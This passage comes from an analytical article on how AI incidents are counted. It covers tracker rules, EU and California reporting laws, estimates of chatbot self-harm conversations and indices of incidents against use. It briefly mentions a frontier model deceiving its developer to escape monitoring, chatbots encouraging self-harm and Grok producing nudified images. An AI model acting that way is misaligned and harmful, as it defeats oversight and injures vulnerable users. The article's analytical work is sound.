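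A tracker that had excluded Lake's case in March would have missed a real AI failure, at least until he confessed. Another tracker, from Legal AI Governance, handles the problem better in its entry for *Prososki v. Regan*. The entry lists the tool as unspecified AI and notes in the same field that Lake denied using any, while the opposing side said he had. Anyone counting entries can then decide whether to include it.

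### Do allegations and misuse inflate the figure?

These cases support two different complaints about incident totals. One is that allegations may be false or may blame AI for harms it did not cause. Newsroom America makes a version of this complaint against Axis, not the AIID, and it concerns only one of 48 entries. The other is that readers learn little about the reliability of AI systems from cases of deliberate misuse. In 2021 the researchers Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner wrote about "AI accidents", a term that, as Paeth and colleagues note, nominally excludes deliberate harm. A count of accidents in this sense would leave out much of the growth since 2023. Arnold was not an opponent of the AIID, however, and had contributed to its first definition of an incident.

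The main defence, from Paeth and colleagues, is that uncertainty about cause has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity and should not stop it for AI. Drug safety is an even closer parallel. American rules require manufacturers to report adverse events that follow the use of a medicine "whether or not considered drug related". A doctor who sees one patient with liver failure can't know whether a new pill caused it, but if every doctor waited for proof before reporting, nobody would notice that forty patients on the same pill had the same problem.

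In drug safety, low reporting thresholds are useful because investigators later sort the reports. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that a report doesn't establish that a drug caused an event, and that the number of reports can't show how common a side effect is. Researchers follow up suspicious patterns with studies that compare patients who took the drug with those who didn't. AI incident reporting has no comparable second stage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature, and says that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event.

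The study of nine safety-critical industries also helps explain why the dispute persists. A reporting system can help people learn from past harm or hold companies to account for it, but few systems do both well because the two goals favour opposite designs. A company will report a near miss more freely if it doesn't expect a fine. It makes sense to collect doubtful cases and misuse as well as failures when the goal is learning, but a figure used to judge the industry's record needs a stricter standard of evidence. The AIID was created to help prevent repeated harms, and problems arise when people use its total to judge that record.

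So the defenders are right about what belongs in the archive, and the objections apply mainly to the single total that people take from it. Publishing separate totals for misuse and failure, and for allegations and findings, would answer much of the criticism. The AIID's classification schemes could help, since one marks whether facts about a failure are known or only potential, but in 2024 editors had applied that scheme to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, failure and security breaches, but they use these as overlapping categories for analysis, so one incident can fall under several.

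### What the law counts

Legislators who require companies to report incidents have to define incidents more narrowly, because companies that fail to report may face penalties. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California followed that September with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models.

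The EU's AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report these incidents to national authorities. They must report once they establish that their system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

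The Act therefore sets a high threshold for severity but only a moderate one for evidence of cause. A reasonable likelihood is less than proof but more than an allegation in a lawsuit.

SB 53 is far narrower. It requires developers of "frontier" models, defined by the very large amount of computing used to train them, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. This is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as help with making a biological weapon. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model also counts if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic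 risk.

The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to the same kinds of event, assuming each took place within the law's jurisdiction.

| Event | AIID | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's suicide after long use of a chatbot | Incident, worded as alleged | Severe enough; a duty to report depends on the type of system or model and on a reasonably likely causal link | No |
| Deepfake romance scam | Incident | Probably not | No |
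| Officer tracks his wife with a plate reader | Incident | Possible breach of rights, but the reader is probably not a high-risk system | No |
| Lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented | Incident | Probably not; the high-risk list covers AI that assists judges, not lawyers | No |
| Frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is harmed | Usually an issue | No, without one of the listed harms | Yes, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

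The first four events would each add one to the AIID's total but nothing to California's. The last would count toward California's total but probably not the AIID's, since the database requires a harm or near harm. Both counts could therefore be correct even if a state register of critical safety incidents stayed almost empty in a year when the AIID's count rose by half.

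## How many harms, and how much use, stand behind a record

Once an event qualifies as an incident, someone still has to decide how many records it gets. A yearly total counts each record as one, even though one suicide may appear in a tracker several times and a single record may cover thousands of forged images.

### One event, several records

AIM may accidentally log a later lawsuit as a new incident, but the AIID's rules deliberately allow some double counting. Suppose a network of fake accounts spreads forged videos before an election, and one video leads a candidate to file a complaint. Under the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, editors may open one record for the campaign and another for the video, and the same article can support both. Editors should link the two records and avoid creating one for every post. The separate record for the video helps anyone searching for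 the candidate's case, but the total rises by two instead of one.

One incident record can cover several harmful events, because editors can group variants with a known incident instead of opening a new record. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as the known incident and has similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced the idea in December 2022, when the number of incidents had more than doubled in a year and they expected generative AI to make the curve "vertical".

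Editors can still give a repeat event its own incident if grouping would hide a different place, actor or official response. To group events, they also need to know which system was involved, and if nobody has identified it, the guide recommends linking the events as related incidents. Victims of fraud rarely learn what software the fraudster used, so a run of similar deepfake scams will probably produce more incidents than a run of similar failures by one well-known chatbot.

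Researchers who combine databases face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as they stood in September 2026 and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. That is fewer than the 9,218 that Mengesha and colleagues reported for AIM alone a few months earlier. Only 6,129 of the merged incidents come solely from AIM, so about a third or more of AIM's records either failed the screening or duplicated other records.

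They first used a language model to discard AIM records in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. Software then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and the model judged which ones described the same incident. They instructed it to keep records apart in doubtful cases, because "a wrong merge erases an incident" while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. AIM dates its records by the news report, so a report of a lawsuit filed months after a death could easily fall outside the 45 days. The 9,001 therefore probably still contains duplicates.

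A merged dataset also tends to resemble its largest source. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, excluding duplicates, of which 86% came from AIM and only 47 incidents from the AIID.

### One record, many harms

In 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues count this as one incident. They also count a study of five companies' speech recognition systems as one. Those systems made almost twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, and nobody knows how many people the errors affected. In the children's dataset, a single case covers the pupils at a Spanish school who used an app to make fake nude images of their female classmates.

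The gap was far wider in early January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images Grok posted over 24 hours and estimated that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudified", Bloomberg reported. That is about 160,000 in a day, or more than 400 for every incident in the AI Index's total for 2025. The estimate covers one day at the height of the episode, and some of the images may have shown people who had consented or who didn't exist. The AIID's rules don't allow a separate record for each image, so an episode like this adds one incident to the total, or perhaps a handful.

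The number of records can also stay the same while the number of harms they cover changes. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for wrongful arrests that followed a facial recognition error and estimate how many harms each record covered. It found six matching records in 2022, covering an estimated six harms, and six in 2024, covering an estimated 15 to 71. That doesn't prove that wrongful arrests increased, since the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each of those years.

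The model found 21 records of deepfake investment scams in 2025, covering between 23 and 970,166 harms. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Most victims never complain, and those who do may not know that AI was involved.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In their most detailed case study, Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many conversations a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when people in the United States come to it for support with them. The answers differ enormously depending on the source.

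| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Harms those AIID records stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations where this harm could occur | 4 million | 12 million |

Most of AIM's 77 matches for 2025 were repeated coverage of the same deaths and lawsuits, or composite narratives, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. When the researchers removed both, three individual cases remained. An analyst counting raw matches would have reported a nearly tenfold rise from 2024, although individual cases rose only from one to three.

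The AIID's 12 matches were just as mixed. Six were about individuals, and three were about safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers. The other three were composite narratives: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The last two account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Under the October 2026 guide, editors would normally treat composite narratives without identifiable events as issues, and would leave out test failures that had no consequences outside the test, so half of the 12 might not count as incidents today.

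The estimates in the millions refer to something different. They count conversations that went badly, most of which presumably did not end in injury, and whether a chatbot's reply contributed to any particular death is a separate question. Dividing harmful conversations by all the conversations at risk gives a rate of 60% in 2024 (2.4 million out of 4 million) and 33% in 2025 (4 million out of 12 million). The change in the rate is

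$$\frac{4/12}{2.4/4} = \frac{0.33}{0.60} \approx 0.56$$

so the rate fell by about 44%. The paper gives almost the same factor, 0.55, but prints the sum upside down, as 3/1.7, which would be a rise of 76%. The correct sum divides the growth in harm (1.7) by the growth in exposure (3).

Harm per conversation fell while exposure rose, which the researchers label "mitigating". They would have used "escalating" if both had risen. The label "mitigating" can mislead readers who don't see the figures, because the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds.

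The paper gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%. To calculate it, the researchers assumed that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A program then drew many random values around the estimates and classified each result. About 82% of the draws were classified as mitigating. A further adjustment lowers the weights when the direction of a trend is in doubt, which leaves 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

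The 58.6% is only as reliable as the two error factors, which are rough guesses. The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of conversations by 50%, harm and exposure would both be 50% too high and the rate wouldn't change.

### How much depends on OpenAI

The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot in 2024 and 2025 to estimate exposure. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave an "undesired" response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October,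 after two updates. The 60% rate for 2024 is therefore an assumption, and the 33% rate for 2025 is an average of the three percentages, weighted by use.

Other companies may not have improved as much. If ChatGPT had 60% of use and its rivals gave undesired responses 60% of the time all year, the combined rate for 2025 would be about 44%, with 5.3 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. Even if every such conversation on a rival chatbot had gone badly from August onwards, the rate would still have fallen, to about 53%. That fall depends on OpenAI's account of its own product. If ChatGPT hadn't improved either, the rate would have stayed at 60% and there would have been 7.2 million harmful conversations.

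The absolute figures are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI measured undesired responses on "challenging" conversations, and a model that fails 60% of hard cases probably fails a smaller share of ordinary ones. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million may therefore be much too high. But the researchers note that models can get worse over long conversations, and that some users choose a model other than the default.

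Their study of self-driving cars has better data. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. "Mitigating" gets a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo, but the crash count comes from mandatory reports.

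### An index of incidents and use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) attempted a similar comparison for advanced AI as a whole. Trout works for an AI insurance company. The team wanted something like the road-safety measure of deaths per mile driven, so they built one index of incidents and another of use, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative or other advanced AI, lawsuits over such systems, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' series include banned accounts, moderation decisions and reports of child abuse material. The use index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of data models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the use index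 19.26, so incidents relative to use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after dropping each series and then each pair. It fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception was the combination that left only the companies' own figures, which have little data for 2023. The exact percentage is less certain. If a plain average of four series is 3.77, dropping one of them can't raise it above 5.03, but the paper reports 5.94 without the AIID. How the researchers handled the missing 2023 data may explain the discrepancy.

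They read the ratio as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use. But they suspect that news coverage increasingly misses incidents as AI becomes routine, and that this outweighs the extra attention AI receives. If so, the ratio would have fallen even if AI were no safer. The companies' figures have a different bias, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations. Those figures also include harms the company prevented.

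A comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. At the other extreme, AIID incidents roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025 while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell by 91%.

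That second comparison uses the wrong kind of exposure for much of the AIID. A pensioner who gets a call from a cloned voice may never have used AI, and the number of such calls has little to do with what companies spend on software. The relevant exposure is the number of attempted scams, which nobody records. Mengesha and colleagues labelled deepfake investment scams unclassifiable partly for this reason. The falling ratio is decent evidence that chatbots and business tools cause fewer reported problems per use, but it is weak evidence about fraud.

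### Severity ratings

Individual cases can also get worse while the rate falls. Trout and colleagues argue that the most serious incidents involving advanced AI have become more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Those are selected examples, and rating the severity of every incident would test the claim better.

The MIT tracker that Booth used has a language model rate the severity of the harm in each incident, so readers can separate deaths from corrected court filings, which the total counts equally. A series limited to the most severe incidents may also be more reliable than the full count, since journalists are less likely to ignore a death. But the ratings don't measure how many people were harmed or how much people used AI, and adding them up doesn't give the total harm.

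Accuracy is another concern. Simon Mylius, who created the tracker, also co-wrote the study with Mengesha and colleagues, which tested its own language model against human raters. On whether an incident matched the question, the model's answers matched the raters' about as well as the raters' matched each other's, though only three or four people took part in each test. The raters also scored severity and the number of harms, but the paper doesn't report agreement on either. A range like 23 to 970,166 suggests that the number of harms, at least, is often little more than a guess.

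### Episodes inside AI companies

In September 2026 Axios reported that AI companies had tens of thousands of episodes under review, far more than the AIID's 362 incidents for 2025. The companies' figure is not necessarily the true total of incidents, of which the press reports only a small part.

The two figures count different things. An episode under review is a case that a person or software has flagged, and it may turn out to be harmless. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, even a real malfunction usually isn't a near harm if the system's own safeguard stopped it. A company might reasonably review thousands of such events, none of which would belong in the AIID.

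The companies' figure also depends on how closely they monitor their systems. A company that doubled its monitoring could report twice as many episodes even if its models behaved the same. Adding these episodes to incidents from the news would also count some events twice, because a few have presumably reached the press. Removing the duplicates would require a list of the episodes with dates and descriptions, but the figure is only a total.
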